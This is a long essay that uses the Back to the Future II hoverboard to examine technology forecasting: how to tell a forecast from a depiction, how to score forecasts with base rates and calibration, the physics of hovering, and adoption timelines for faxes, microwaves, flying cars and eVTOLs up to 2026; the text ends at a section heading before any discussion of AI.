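# Hoverboards by 2015: why popular technology forecasts come too early, and what follows for AI

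## What the film showed, and whether it was a forecast

Universal Pictures released *Back to the Future Part II*, an American science fiction comedy and the second film in a trilogy, on November 22, 1989. Robert Zemeckis directed it and Bob Gale wrote the screenplay. In the first act, a teenager, Marty McFly, and his inventor friend Doc Brown travel by time machine from 1985 to October 21, 2015, to keep Marty's future son out of jail.

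The 2015 they find is full of gadgets. Cars fly in lanes above the town, and a salesman will convert an ordinary one for $39,999.95. A home reactor, "Mr. Fusion", turns household garbage into power. The middle-aged Marty takes a video call on the flat screen in his living room and then learns by fax that he has lost his job. There are fax machines in nearly every room of the house and on street corners. Drones film the news, shoes lace themselves, and a tiny pizza swells to full size in a "hydrator". When a gang chases the young Marty through town, he escapes on a hoverboard, a skateboard with no wheels that floats above the ground. Den of Geek's *Back To The Future Part II* (2014) lists dozens of such details.

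No shop sold Marty's hoverboard in 2015, and the few working prototypes had severe limits. The board has become the stock example of a technology forecast that came too early. It supports a lesson about forecasts, of AI or anything else, only if somebody actually made the forecast.

### What the makers were after

By their own account, Bob Gale and Robert Zemeckis filled their 2015 mostly with jokes. In GamesBeat's *Back to the Future co-writer Bob Gale shares the secrets of playing*, an interviewer asked Gale whether they had wanted a realistic 2015 or good gags, and he answered, "The second one." They assumed they would get the future wrong and decided to have fun with it. In a DVD commentary that Inverse quotes, Zemeckis said he doesn't really like films that try to predict the future and that the 2015 scenes were the least enjoyable part of the trilogy to shoot.

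Gale's account of the gadgets' origins has little to do with engineering. The first film had a skateboard chase, so the sequel needed one with the skateboard of thirty years later. The first film ended with a flying DeLorean, so the sequel had to have flying cars, though Gale didn't expect real ones by 2015. In Today's *'Back to the Future Part II' writer Bob Gale talks about his* (2015), he said that Pizza Hut wanted a place in the story and got one through the hydrator. When the interviewer asked why hoverboards fail over water, he laughed, said he didn't know, and guessed that it had to do with magnetic fields.

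*Disappointed that 'Back to the Future Part II' promised you a hoverboard* (Marcus, 2015) points out that some research did go into the film. Gale had read articles about thumbprint identification while it was in development. He knew that manufacturers were designing flat televisions, and that people had been predicting video phones since the 1964 World's Fair in New York. In *Back to the Future Part II Screenwriter Never Saw Smartphones Coming*, a Time reprint of a *Hollywood Reporter* article, he says he would have bet money on the flat screen and the video call.

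These are the nearest things to forecasts in the film, but they deserve less weight because Gale described his bets only after they had proved right. For example, he told *The Hollywood Reporter* that the news drone "was just a joke", but told Today that the drones were a home run.

If the film contains a sincere forecast that failed, the fax machines are a better example than the hoverboard. Gale told Today that in 1989 it simply looked as if there would be more and more faxes, and nobody has a motive to invent a failed expectation. He extended a rising trend and missed the mobile phone entirely. Lienhard, of the University of Houston, argues more generally that predictions extrapolate and so cannot allow for the next invention.

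### The hoverboards that parents had supposedly banned

Zemeckis did make one serious-sounding claim about hoverboards, but it was about 1989 rather than 2015. In a half-hour NBC special promoting the film, hosted by the comic actor Leslie Nielsen, he said that the boards hover on magnetic energy, that "they've been around for years", and that parents' groups had stopped toy makers from selling them. He added that the crew had got hold of some. ScreenCrush traces the rumor that hoverboards were real to this special. Gizmodo notes that Zemeckis was smirking, and any adult could tell from this that he was joking, but plenty of children could not.

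Mental Floss' *When People Thought the 'Back to the Future II' Hoverboard Was Real* reports that parents rang Industrial Light & Magic, which made the film's effects, to ask where they could buy a hoverboard. It also describes a December 1989 letter to the *Miami Herald* from a reader whose brother had told him that the boards were real but too dangerous to sell legally. Amblin, the production company, replied that Zemeckis had been joking and that it was now hearing from parents who wanted hoverboards outlawed. Mattel, whose logo is on Marty's board, had opened a telephone line to help customers assemble Christmas toys, and callers swamped it with hoverboard questions. A spokesman said that Mattel told callers with a sense of humor to "wait until 2015".

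Children added details to the rumor that hoverboards were real. In one version recorded by Snopes, a fact-checking site, a tester had died and a lawsuit had kept the product off the market. In fact, the crew fastened boards to the actors' feet and hung the actors from a rig on a truck. Fandom quotes Gale as later saying on the film's commentary track, "kids, hoverboards are not real." Still, when the comedy company Funny or Die released a fake demonstration in 2014 with Christopher Lloyd, who plays Doc Brown, some viewers took it seriously.

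Jammed telephone lines and a letter to a newspaper show that the belief existed and spread, but not how common it was, because nobody counted the believers. The same evidence also bears on the makers' intentions and, unlike Gale's interviews, dates from the time. It shows that in December 1989 the people responsible for the hoverboard were already joking about its arrival in 2015.

### Forecast and depiction

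In this report, a *forecast* is a claim that something will happen by a stated date, or with a stated probability, made in order to be right. A *depiction* is a picture of the future made for a story, a joke or an advertisement, with no claim that it will come true. The hoverboard is a depiction. The date on the DeLorean's dashboard is part of the setting, like the year at the start of a historical novel. *2015* (Oseman, 2015), a cinematographer's defense of the film, argues that a filmmaker's job is to build a world that suits the story, and that this film's story is a comedy.

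*Minority Report* is a harder case. Steven Spielberg's 2002 thriller is set in 2054, when the Washington police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. Spielberg consulted experts before he had a script. According to MIT News' *MIT grad directs Spielberg in the science of moviemaking*, he convened fifteen people in 1999 for a three-day conference on life in 2054, including the novelist Douglas Coupland, the urban planner Peter Calthorpe and the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier. The film's production designer, Alex McDowell, remembered two days and a dozen experts in MIT's *Notes following the Science in Hollywood* (2003). The experts supported some of the designers' ideas and talked them out of others. The crew later visited the MIT Media Lab, where they met John Underkoffler, a researcher. McDowell hired him, and he advised the filmmakers on science until the end of production.

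*Minority Report* is a well-informed depiction of 2054 rather than a forecast. The experts never reached a consensus, so Spielberg had no agreed view of that year to put on screen, and he overrode their advice when it got in the way of a scene. McDowell's team objected to the gloves that Tom Cruise wears to operate his computer, and to phones that looked like the phones of the day, since the technologists they had talked to expected phones to shrink into jewelry or clothing. Spielberg kept both because a contemporary audience would recognize them at once. Lanier (2002), in *A Minority within the Minority*, complained that the gloves were out of date before the film opened and that only the "least noble" of his ideas had survived. The experts may well have made forecasts in that hotel in Santa Monica, but anyone who wants to grade them needs the transcript of the meeting, because the film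 changed what they said.

For comparison, Smithsonian Magazine's *Sit Back and Plug In* reprints an article by the writer Philip Wylie from the January 1950 issue of *Redbook*. Wylie wrote that in fifty years the average American would spend about five hours a day in a "Telesense" room, wearing a suit of metal, plastic and fluid inside an electromagnetic field. The suit was far-fetched, but the article was still a forecast, because it gave a date and a quantity and Wylie asked readers to cut it out so that their grandchildren could check it.

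Wylie's error was an *overshoot*, meaning that the forecast date passed without the technology having arrived. The term applies whether the technology comes late or never. An *undershoot* is the opposite error, in which the technology arrives before the forecast date. Someone who predicted in 1989 that flat televisions would not reach ordinary homes until 2040 would have undershot.

A date alone doesn't make a claim a forecast, though. *This Week* magazine ran a picture of a flying family car on November 30, 1958. Gizmodo's *Flying Family Car (1958)* paraphrases the magazine as promising that the car could be a reality within two years. If the magazine did write "could", the promise couldn't be proved wrong. The history site Flying Cars and Food Pills describes another picture from the period, "Your Flying Car of 1967", as "a promise never meant to be kept." The definition of a forecast relies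 on intention, which is hard to check from outside. A more practical test is whether the wording is precise enough to settle a bet.

By that test Gale did make a forecast, though not in 1989. Around the anniversary, he discussed the film's video waiters with GamesBeat and said that human waiters would be gone within five years, but they were not.

### How the anniversary turned gags into predictions

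The coverage around October 2015 mostly ignored the distinction between showing a technology and forecasting it. IndustryWeek's *Back to the Future Part II* (2015) described gadgets that the film's writers had "anticipated" and that had "failed to materialize". Scientific American's *Back to the Future, Part II Predicted Techno-Marvels of October 21, 2015* (2015) used the word "predicted" in its headline and called the film "spot-on" about many devices. The graders all worked in much the same way. They picked an object on the screen, asked whether it existed yet, and recorded a hit or a miss. But only a claim can be right or wrong, so where the film made no claim about the future, the graders had to supply one.

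Even people who knew the film wasn't a forecast sometimes treated it as one. In a 2015 piece for The Henry Ford, *Back to the Future Part II*, museum curator Matt Anderson wrote that the film's creators knew they would miss and so exaggerated deliberately. A few paragraphs later he counted a Pontiac dealership in the background of a shot as a mistake, because General Motors had dropped the brand in 2009. By the anniversary Gale himself was telling Hundreds, "of course we predicted 2015."

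These tallies are nearly worthless as measurements because the score depends so much on who decides what counts as a hit. Scientific American discusses nine technologies and gives no total, but a generous reader could count six as hits: artificial intelligence, fingerprint identification, electronic displays, the internet, mobile phones and bionic implants. The evidence for the internet is the film's fax machines. The evidence for mobile phones is the telephone booths on every street, from which the magazine concludes that the film "accurately predicted our constant connectedness". Gale calls faxes and mobile phones two of his clearest misses. If we accept his judgment, the score drops from six out of nine to four.

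Den of Geek grades the film even more loosely. It gives the film credit for food getting smaller, and for a heap of discarded laserdiscs in an alley, because the format did become obsolete. A grader can arrive at almost any score because there are dozens of details to choose from and no rule for matching them to reality.

Some hits were also very easy. When *Minority Report* opened, Gentile (2002) pointed out in *In the future, eyes are the window to the wallet* that cash machines that scan the retina and supermarket checkouts that read a thumbprint already existed. A film set decades later takes very little risk by showing such things. A fair test would fix the list of claims and the standard for each one before the date arrives, then compare the film's accuracy with that of a person who assumed in 1989 that 2015 would differ only by what laboratories were already demonstrating. Nobody did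 this for *Back to the Future Part II*, and the film made so few claims that such a test may not be possible.

### What a real hoverboard forecast would have needed

Someone making the forecast properly in 1989 might have claimed that by October 21, 2015, a shop would sell a board without wheels that could carry an adult over ordinary pavement.

The forecaster would then attach a *probability*, from 0 (certain not to happen) to 1 (certain to happen). The absence of the board in 2015 doesn't refute a forecast of 5%, or even 40%, but it counts more heavily against the 40%. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 5% forecast scores 0.05² = 0.0025 and the 40% forecast scores 0.4² = 0.16.

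To find a sensible number, the forecaster could use a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to this one to learn from. One candidate is personal flying machines that somebody had promised by a date. These include the *This Week* car for 1960, the flying car of 1967, and the flying cars promised for 1985 in a television documentary that Gale saw as a boy. Another candidate, and a much more encouraging one, is household electronics already in development, such as the flat television. The hoverboard looks more like the flying cars, because in 1989 no laboratory had anything like it close to sale. But that is a judgment, and reasonable people could choose different classes and get very different numbers.

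The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred in the reference class. None of the three flying cars reached family garages by its date, so the base rate is zero out of three. Three cases are too few to show that the probability is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one to the successes and two to the cases, which gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%. Thirty failures out of thirty would give 1/32, or about 3%. The selection of cases is a worse problem than their number. These three promises are on record largely because they look funny now, and a collection of famous failures will always make failure look normal.

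*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. About 70% of the things that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely should happen, so no single result can establish calibration. Gale told GamesBeat that he and Zemeckis were "99 percent sure" that people in 2015 would feel nostalgic about the 1980s. They were right, but they would also have been right if they had said 60%. Only a long list of their predictions, with the probabilities written down in advance, could show which figure was justified. Similarly, a skeptic in 1989 who gave the hoverboard and ninety-nine other gadgets a 5% chance each, and then saw thirty of the others reach the shops, would have been right about the hoverboard but poorly calibrated.

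## Why no board floats over an ordinary street

Marty's hoverboard carries a rider over any solid ground. It has no audible engine and blows no dust about, and nobody has laid a track for it. Engineers have built boards that meet some of these conditions, but every known way to hover breaks at least one of them. (The two-wheeled scooters that shops sold as "hoverboards" in 2015 don't hover at all.)

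A rider and board with a combined mass of 90 kg weigh 883 newtons (N, the unit of force). For as long as they hover, the board has to push down on something with that much force. A skateboard pushes on the pavement through its wheels, but a board without wheels has to push on the air or, from a distance, on the ground.

### Pushing on air

Fans hold a board up by throwing air downward. The least power that this takes follows from school mechanics. Let A be the area of the fans, ρ the density of the air, v the speed of the air as it passes through the fans, and w its speed in the stream below. Each second a mass ρAv of still air passes through and gains the speed w, so the upward force, or thrust, is T = ρAvw. The same air gains kinetic energy at the rate ½ρAvw². The fans supply that energy by pushing with force T on air that moves at speed v, which takes a power of Tv. Setting the two equal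 gives w = 2v. The thrust is therefore T = 2ρAv², and solving for v gives the power:

P = Tv = T·√(T/(2ρA))

This figure assumes no motor losses and no turbulence. If fans filled a deck of 0.2 m², a little larger than an ordinary skateboard, v would be about 42 meters per second at an air density of 1.225 kg/m³, and P would be about 37 kilowatts (kW), or 50 horsepower. A good lithium-ion battery stores about 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so 10 kg of battery would last about four minutes even without losses.

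A bigger battery lengthens the flight only up to a point, because the fans have to lift the battery too. The power needed to hover is proportional to total weight^1.5, so the flight is longest when the battery weighs twice as much as everything else. For 80 kg of rider and deck, that means 160 kg of battery, and the flight still lasts under fifteen minutes.

For anyone who wants Marty's board, the wind is a worse problem than the battery. The air leaves the fans at 2v, which is 85 meters per second or 190 miles per hour, well above the threshold for a Category 5 hurricane. Better motors wouldn't slow it, because the moving air holds the rider up. Only larger fans would. To hover on a breeze of 2 meters per second, the board would need less than 900 watts but about 360 m² of fans, which is more than the area of a tennis court.

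Staying close to the ground also saves power. The air can't escape freely, so pressure builds up under the deck (pilots call this ground effect). A hovercraft uses a skirt, a flexible curtain, to trap the air. The pressure under the 0.2 m² deck (80 by 25 cm) has to be T/A, about 4,400 pascals or 4% of atmospheric pressure, and the fans only need to replace the air that leaks out around the edge. They would need roughly 8 kW with a gap of 1 cm and 20 kW with a gap of 2.5 cm. At about 5 cm, there is no saving. A skirted board is therefore practical on a smooth floor but much less so on a street with curbs and potholes. The leaking air also still comes out at 85 meters per second. In 2004 the television program *MythBusters* made such a board from a surfboard and a leaf blower, and it didn't work very well.

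The ArcaBoard, which the aerospace company Arca announced on Christmas Eve 2015, used larger fans. New Atlas' *ArcaBoard* describes a 145 by 76 cm slab with 36 electric fans and 1,913 N of thrust, which the company said would cruise up to a foot above concrete, sand or water. It cost $19,900, and Digital Trends later reported a cut to $14,900. The battery lasted six minutes at most, or three in the version for heavier riders.

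If the thrust were spread over the whole slab, the ideal power for our 90 kg would fall from 37 kW to 16 kW. But the ArcaBoard itself weighs 82 kg, and adding an 80 kg rider raises the ideal power to 38 kW, which cancels the reduction from the larger area. TechRadar's *This hoverboard costs more than some cars, flies for six minutes* gives the installed power as 203 kW. Six minutes at that power would require about 80 kg of battery, almost the weight of the entire board, so it presumably hovers well below full power. The specifications are the company's own, but they are at least believable, and they allow for a rider of about 113 kg if all the thrust goes into lift.

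Burning fuel avoids the battery's weight problem, because kerosene holds nearly fifty times as much energy per kilogram as the battery assumed above. On August 4, 2019, the French inventor Franky Zapata crossed the English Channel standing on his jet-powered Flyboard Air. According to DW's *'Flyboard' inventor flies across English Channel* (2019), he covered 35 kilometers in just over 20 minutes, at up to 190 kilometers per hour. But The Guardian's *How the Flyboard Air works* (2019) reports that the pilot's backpack holds only ten minutes of fuel, and Zapata had to stop halfway to refuel. Small jet engines push a narrow stream of gas very fast, which takes more power than getting the same lift from a wide, slow stream. The electronics community site element14 reports that each of the four main engines on an earlier version produced 250 horsepower. If that figure is right, their total is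 about twenty times the ideal power of the small fan board.

Fan boards are still appearing, but recent ones are much closer to small helicopters than to skateboards. IBTimes UK's *Green Goblin Is No Longer Just Fiction* (2026) covers Song Xingyu, a 26-year-old Chinese inventor who flew an electric board with ten propulsion units in October 2026. Local accounts say he covered a little over 300 meters in about two minutes, though nobody has certified the figures. The Chinese startup CoolFly is offering the Urban, an aircraft flown standing up, for $99,999. SlashGear's *Chinese Startup Unveils $100K 'Urban VTOL'* reports a flight time of 11 minutes and an estimated delivery date of 2027.

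### Pushing on the ground

Zemeckis joked that the boards ran on magnetic energy, and magnets do look more promising. They make no wind, and in principle a magnetic force can hold something up without using power, just as a table holds up a lamp.

An ordinary street gives a magnet almost nothing to push against, because asphalt and concrete are barely magnetic. The Earth's main field reaches everywhere, but it is so nearly uniform that it pulls on one end of a magnet almost exactly as hard as it pushes on the other. The board needs 883 newtons of lift, but the net force on 10 kg of the strongest permanent magnets is less than a ten-millionth of a newton.

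Burying magnets in the street would supply the force but not the stability. Simon, Boamfa and colleagues (1999), in *Magnet levitation at your fingertips*, state the obstacle, which physicists call Earnshaw's theorem: static magnetic and gravitational forces, in any combination, cannot hold a stationary object made of fixed magnets in stable equilibrium. For an object to float stably, a nudge in any direction must produce a force that brings it back. In terms of energy, the object has to sit at the bottom of a bowl. But the magnetic energy U of a magnet with a fixed orientation obeys

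∂²U/∂x² + ∂²U/∂y² + ∂²U/∂z² = 0

in empty space. Each term measures how sharply the energy curves along one direction. Since they add up to zero, energy that curves upward in one direction has to curve downward in another, so the shape is a saddle and the magnet slides off. Gravity doesn't help, because its energy rises in a straight line with height and has no curvature. Letting the magnet turn freely makes things no better, as anyone knows who has tried to float one magnet on another and watched it flip over.

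The British inventor Colin Furze tried to build Marty's board out of permanent magnets. According to New Atlas' *Mad genius attempts hoverboard build, fails, but lands a floating board*, the upper deck floated within three minutes of the first prototype, but keeping it in place took at least seven or eight prototypes. The final version has tubes and bearings to stop the deck from drifting sideways, and a second deck with wheels underneath.

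Static electricity would not work either. The theorem also covers electric charges, and a charged board would attract the neutral ground beneath it. Even if someone charged the street to repel the board, the field could not exceed about 3 million volts per meter, because air then breaks down into sparks. A field of that strength could lift less than a kilogram on a 0.2 m² board.

The theorem has exceptions, though. It assumes magnets of fixed strength, and Berry and Geim (1997) point out in *Of flying frogs and levitrons* that it doesn't apply to induced magnetism, which appears in a material only in response to an outside field. Water has this kind of magnetism and slightly repels a magnet. UC Riverside's physics FAQ notes that a Dutch laboratory has levitated water droplets and frogs, but only inside a hollow coil and with some of the strongest fields anyone can make. *Stable levitation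 of ring magnets* (2026) also lists gyroscopic stabilization, in which the floating magnet spins like a top. Two exceptions, currents in a metal floor and superconductors over a magnetic track, have carried a person on a board.

**Eddy currents.** When a magnet moves past a copper sheet, its changing field drives circulating currents, called eddy currents, in the metal. These currents make their own magnetic field, which opposes the change and pushes the magnet away. A board that hovers in place therefore has to keep its magnets moving. The Hendo hoverboard, which the California company Arx Pax launched in October 2014, uses motors to do this. Hackaday's *The Hoverboard You Can Build At Home* (2014) explains from the patent that the motors spin rotors of permanent magnets in a Halbach array, which strengthens the field on one side and cancels it on the other. The strong side faces the floor.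 If one corner of the board sinks, the currents under it grow and push it back up. Fixed magnets in the floor could do that too, but they would also push the board to one side. A flat copper sheet doesn't, because the currents form directly under the board wherever it goes.

In *Startup working to turn hoverboards into reality*, Mendoza (2014) describes riding a 90-pound prototype of the Hendo board, which floated about an inch above a copper surface for around 15 minutes per charge, with "a high-pitched engine scream". Hendo's crowdfunding page on Kickstarter gives a height of about half an inch under a 250-pound load and a price of $10,000 for each of the first ten boards. In *Watch a Flying Hoverboard* (Koch, 2015), founder Greg Henderson claims that the board needs 40 watts per kilogram, a quarter of what a helicopter uses. By comparison, the ideal small fan board needs over 400. Most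 of the Hendo board's power goes into heating the floor and running the motors.

Aluminum works as well as copper, even under concrete, but asphalt alone conducts far too poorly. The newest examples have the same limit. *Два ротора и неодимовые магниты по схеме Хальбаха* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a miniature board by the hobbyist Jake Rogers, with two rotors of twelve magnets each. The rotors turn in opposite directions because the board spun out of control with a single motor. It carries its own batteries and floats above a thick copper plate. Rogers plans a full-size board, which will also need a conducting floor.

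Superconductors are materials that, below a critical temperature, lose all electrical resistance and expel magnetic fields from their interior. According to the University of Sussex's *How does the Lexus hoverboard actually work?*, the Slide, a board that the carmaker Lexus showed in 2015, relies on both this expulsion, called the Meissner effect, and flux pinning. Flux pinning occurs in certain superconductors, where some of the field passes through in thin threads that catch on defects in the material. Lifting, lowering or tilting the board would pull the threads off these defects, so the board resists those movements. It can still glide along the track because the track's magnetic field is the same along its length.

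The Slide comes closer to Marty's board than anything else, since it needs no motor and makes no wind. It floats because superconductors inside it, cooled to −197°C by liquid nitrogen, interact with a magnetic track. According to Toyota's *Lexus Hoverboard Ride Revealed* (2015), the force is strong enough for a rider to stand and even jump on the board. The team brought up to 200 meters of track from Dresden and hid it beneath a skate park near Barcelona. In the promotional film the board crosses water, which Marty's can't do, but only because the track continues underneath. Lexus never sold the board. A room-temperature superconductor would remove the need for liquid nitrogen, but the board would still need the track.

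### What a working board says about the date

Some of these obstacles would remain at any price. Nobody can build a stable hoverboard from fixed permanent magnets alone, or a fan board that holds up a rider without a downdraft. Boards such as the Hendo and the Slide work exactly as their makers claim, but only over the right floor. Other obstacles are merely expensive to overcome. A city could pave its sidewalks with aluminum, though a layer 1 cm thick and 2 meters wide would take about 54 tonnes per kilometer. Longer flights on fans are also mostly a matter of batteries and money. Costs can fall, and a forecaster can try to estimate how fast, but there is no similar trend toward making a board that needs copper work without it.

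None of this proves that Marty's board is impossible, since somebody might discover a new way to hover. But a forecaster can't put a date on that discovery when there is no candidate method.

This is why a working demonstration can be impressive but nearly useless for forecasting. Suppose that someone in early 2015 gave a 5% chance to a quiet, trackless hoverboard by 2025, and then saw the Slide. Under Bayes' rule, the Slide should raise that estimate only to the extent that it was more likely to appear if such a board was coming than if it wasn't. The Slide relies on well-understood superconductors and a carmaker's advertising budget, which would have existed either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the forecast should stay close to 5%. A board that floated silently over plain asphalt for ten seconds would be much stronger evidence, even though it would be a much worse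 ride.

Arx Pax shows how a demonstration can mislead the people who built it. Its campaign page put the risk of failing to deliver on its main promise at "nil", because a working hoverboard already existed. It promised a product "ready to be mass produced" by October 21, 2015. That month, Mic's *Hendo 2.0 Hoverboard* reported that the first release was going to ten people. The company had gone through 18 prototypes before the campaign started, and the new version had a better deck, but it still hovered only over metal.

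The wording of a forecast also matters here. The careful 1989 forecast imagined earlier required only that a wheelless board that could carry an adult over pavement be on sale, and didn't mention noise, wind or flying time. Arca began taking orders for the ArcaBoard nine weeks after the deadline, with delivery expected in April 2016. A judge who accepts an 82 kg board lifted by fans would call the forecast a few months late, while one who had Marty's board in mind would say it still hasn't come true.

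## What it means for a technology to arrive

The two judges who disagree about the ArcaBoard have different ideas of what a hoverboard is. Even if they agreed on a definition, they could still disagree about whether "hoverboards by 2015" came true, because the forecast doesn't specify what stage of development or adoption hoverboards had to reach by then. One judge might accept a single working prototype, while the other might require widespread ownership.

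Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, faced the same problem with real forecasts. Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, set out to check at least 400 old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, and graded them by their literal wording. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 counts as realized, because a few people had built and flown them, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then does not. This seems right, although someone reading either forecast in 1960 would probably have pictured a sky full of flying cars.

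### Three dates for each technology

It helps to record three dates for a technology: when somebody first shows that it works, when a product goes on sale, and when the technology comes into common use. In the table below, common use means that roughly half of the homes or offices that could use the technology do so.

| Technology | Working demonstration | Product on sale | Common use |
|---|---|---|---|
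| Fax machine | 1851 | 1865 (public service), 1966 (desktop machine) | late 1980s, in offices |
| Microwave oven | 1945 | 1947 (for restaurants), 1955 (for homes) | late 1980s, in American homes |
| AT&T Picturephone | 1930 (two-way video call) | 1964 (public booths), 1970 (subscriptions) | never |

The fax is older than the telephone. Frederick Bakewell demonstrated a machine that copied handwriting over a wire at London's Great Exhibition in 1851, and Giovanni Caselli's version carried messages between Paris and Lyon for paying customers from 1865. Xerox's 1966 desktop machine took about six minutes to send a page. Offices bought faxes in large numbers only after 1980, when a new international standard let machines from different makers exchange pages in under a minute.

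Microwave ovens went on sale much faster. Percy Spencer, an engineer at Raytheon, heated food with a radar tube in 1945, and two years later the company was selling an oven almost six feet tall that weighed about 750 pounds. A home model followed in 1955 for $1,295, and a countertop model in 1967 for $495. Even so, only about 1% of American households owned a microwave in 1971, compared with about 90% by the late 1990s.

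AT&T's Picturephone was a telephone with a screen and a camera. The company had shown a two-way video call in 1930. It opened public booths in three cities in 1964, where a three-minute call cost at least $16, and began selling subscriptions in Pittsburgh in 1970. Executives expected a million sets in use by 1980, but only a few hundred customers signed up, and AT&T ended the service during the 1970s. A 1965 forecast that offices would be able to order a Picturephone by 1970 would therefore have been right, even though the forecast of a million sets was far too high.

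The time between the first two dates doesn't predict the time between the second and the third. The microwave took two years to go on sale and then about 40 to become common in kitchens. The fax took 14 years to reach the market and then about 120 to become common. The Picturephone took more than 30 years to reach paying customers and never became common.

### Flying cars from 1957 to 2026

Rogers, in *"Back to the Future" is Now*, recalls that *Popular Mechanics* put a flying car on its cover in 1957 but cautioned readers that they would have to wait until 1967. The magazine's February 1951 cover had already shown a man in a hat and overcoat pushing a small yellow helicopter into his suburban garage, according to American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage* (2026). The helicopter was a jet-powered two-seater, and the magazine reported that virtually anybody could learn to fly one in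 two hours.

The Taylor Aerocar, a small car that towed its own wings, first flew in 1949. Open Culture's *A Flying Car Took to the Skies Back in 1949* (2020) shows the last one that its inventor, Moulton Taylor, built. American regulators certified the design in 1956, but Taylor didn't find enough orders to start mass production and built six in all. A forecast in 1957 that flying cars would exist by 1967 was therefore already true when it was made, and arguably they were even on sale. But the forecast that readers cared about, a flying car for an ordinary family, is almost sixty years late.

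Rogers points out that a reasonably priced flying car would still need landing sites, drivers with new skills, and the approval of several government agencies. Flying cars also require awkward engineering compromises. Popular Science's *No jetpacks. Zero flying cars. Where is the future we were promised?* describes the Transition, a two-seater with folding wings from the American company Terrafugia, which can fly up to 400 miles but needs a runway to take off.

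Most of the money and attention has since moved to electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft, or eVTOLs, which rise on several electric rotors. Their makers mostly want to run them as air taxis. The EH216-S, made by the Chinese company EHang, has the strongest claim to have arrived. It has 16 rotors, two seats and no pilot. Chinese regulators have certified the design, the factory and the individual aircraft, and in 2025 they certified EHang's joint venture in Hefei to operate passenger flights. EHang had made more than 5,000 such flights in Hefei by September 2026, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026).

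Sources disagree on whether EHang's pilotless aircraft, the EH216-S, is in commercial service. Moran (2026), in *The flying taxi has been "five years away"*, claimed in July that tickets for sightseeing flights were already on sale in two Chinese cities. On August 10, EHang's *EH216-S Completes Central Asia's First Pilotless Human-Carrying eVTOL Flight* (2026) described the model as "now commercially operated". But a reporter for National Business Daily's *商业化审批延后* (2026) had visited the Hefei site in mid-July and found it still in trial operation, without approval to sell tickets to the public. Visitors could book a flight through an app, which may explain the confusion.

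EHang's own later statements support the reporter. In its second-quarter results of August 25, EHang (2026) described 17 months of "routine trial operations" in Guangzhou and Hefei that would support "future commercial operations". A company has good reason to call its service commercial if it can, so EHang's admission that the service is still on trial is more credible than publicity. The company also told investors that regulators had become more cautious after a serious accident in June involving a different kind of aircraft with a pilot on board, and it withdrew its 2026 revenue target of 600 million yuan. At the end of November, *EHang Aktie*, a German investor analysis, still reported that regular paid flights in China were coming more slowly than hoped.

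Customers can buy the aircraft itself. EHang delivered 36 eVTOLs in the second quarter of 2026, down from 52 a year earlier. So a forecast that "passenger eVTOLs will be on sale by 2026" came true if it meant the aircraft, but not if it meant tickets for a regular public service.

The American company Joby Aviation has a six-year exclusive right to run air taxis in Dubai. The original launch target was 2026 (Khaleej Times, *UAE flying taxis*, 2026). The target is now the first half of 2027, with a starting fleet of two aircraft (Christou, *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch*, 2026). The first two landing sites are ready, but flights can't begin until Joby's aircraft and the remaining operational approvals are in place (Browning, *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service*, 2026).

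Even if the air taxi service launched on time, it would be far from common use. Khaleej Times' *Dubai Marina to DXB in under 10 minutes by air taxi* (2026) puts the newer site's capacity at 84,000 passengers a year, or about 230 a day. Dubai International Airport, at the other end of the route, handles more than 90 million passengers a year, so at full capacity the site would serve fewer than one passenger for every thousand at the airport.

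A technology can also be at different stages in different countries, so a forecast like "air taxis by 2027" needs to specify a place as well as a stage. In November 2026, an EH216-S carried one passenger 380 meters along a runway in Yamanashi, Japan, while journalists watched. Africanews' *Japan* (2026) treats the flight as a demonstration, with regulatory, safety and infrastructure hurdles still ahead, although Chinese regulators had certified the same model long before the flight.

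### When the word moves to a different product

None of these aircraft can drive on roads, as a flying car was supposed to in 1923. Smithsonian Magazine's *1923 Envisions the Two-Wheeled Flying Car of 1973* reprints a description of the "helicar", which would drive through the street, take off from a public square and land wherever its owner wished. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has published predictions with dates attached since 2018, complains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the meaning of the term has changed. He says he was predicting machines that drive on roads and also fly, whereas people now use the term for electric helicopters with several rotors and no wheels.

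The same thing happened to the word "hoverboard" within a few months. Sellers of two-wheeled scooters took the name from the film in 2015. That September the Oxford English Dictionary limited its entry to boards "that Marty McFly would recognize" and said the scooters hadn't been around long enough to be included.

If a grader counts the scooters now called hoverboards, "hoverboards by 2015" becomes a perfect forecast. This is obviously cheating, because the scooters don't float, which is the point of a hoverboard. Other cases are less obvious. In 1964, a forecaster predicted that most families would see each other on the telephone by 2020. They did, on laptops and mobile phones. It would be perverse to mark the forecast wrong because AT&T's desk set had failed, since callers could still see each other.

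A workable approach is to list the features in the original forecast and check the new product against them. The EH216-S fails the 1923 description because it can't drive. It comes closer to the 1951 cover, which described a two-seat helicopter that anyone could fly, and its passenger doesn't even need the two hours of lessons. It still fails because nobody keeps one in a suburban garage. The grader can then record the air taxi as a separate technology with its own dates, to show that something useful arrived without crediting forecasters for something they didn't predict.

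A skeptic can benefit from insisting on the old definition of a technology, just as an enthusiast can benefit from adopting a new one. Brooks predicted that no American with enough money would be able to buy a flying car before 2036. In the same post he mentions a company that has sold six single-seat aircraft at $4 million each. If those count as flying cars, he is wrong by a decade. They don't meet his original definition, and the important thing is that he set it out in advance.

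Brooks does better elsewhere in the post. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach fifty large American cities before 2028, and he now agrees to count services in which a remote human can intervene, which makes his prediction easier to refute. A grader who has to loosen a definition after the fact should do so in the direction that counts against the grader's own side.

His wording for a household robot is also worth copying. He gives three separate dates for a robot that can get around almost any American home: no laboratory demonstration before 2026, no expensive product before 2030 and no affordable one before 2035. For flying cars he includes a measure of use, predicting that they won't reach 0.01% of American cars before 2042. That is about 28,000 of the roughly 280 million cars and light trucks on the road, and anyone with access to registration records could check the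 prediction.

### Brooks's four time scales

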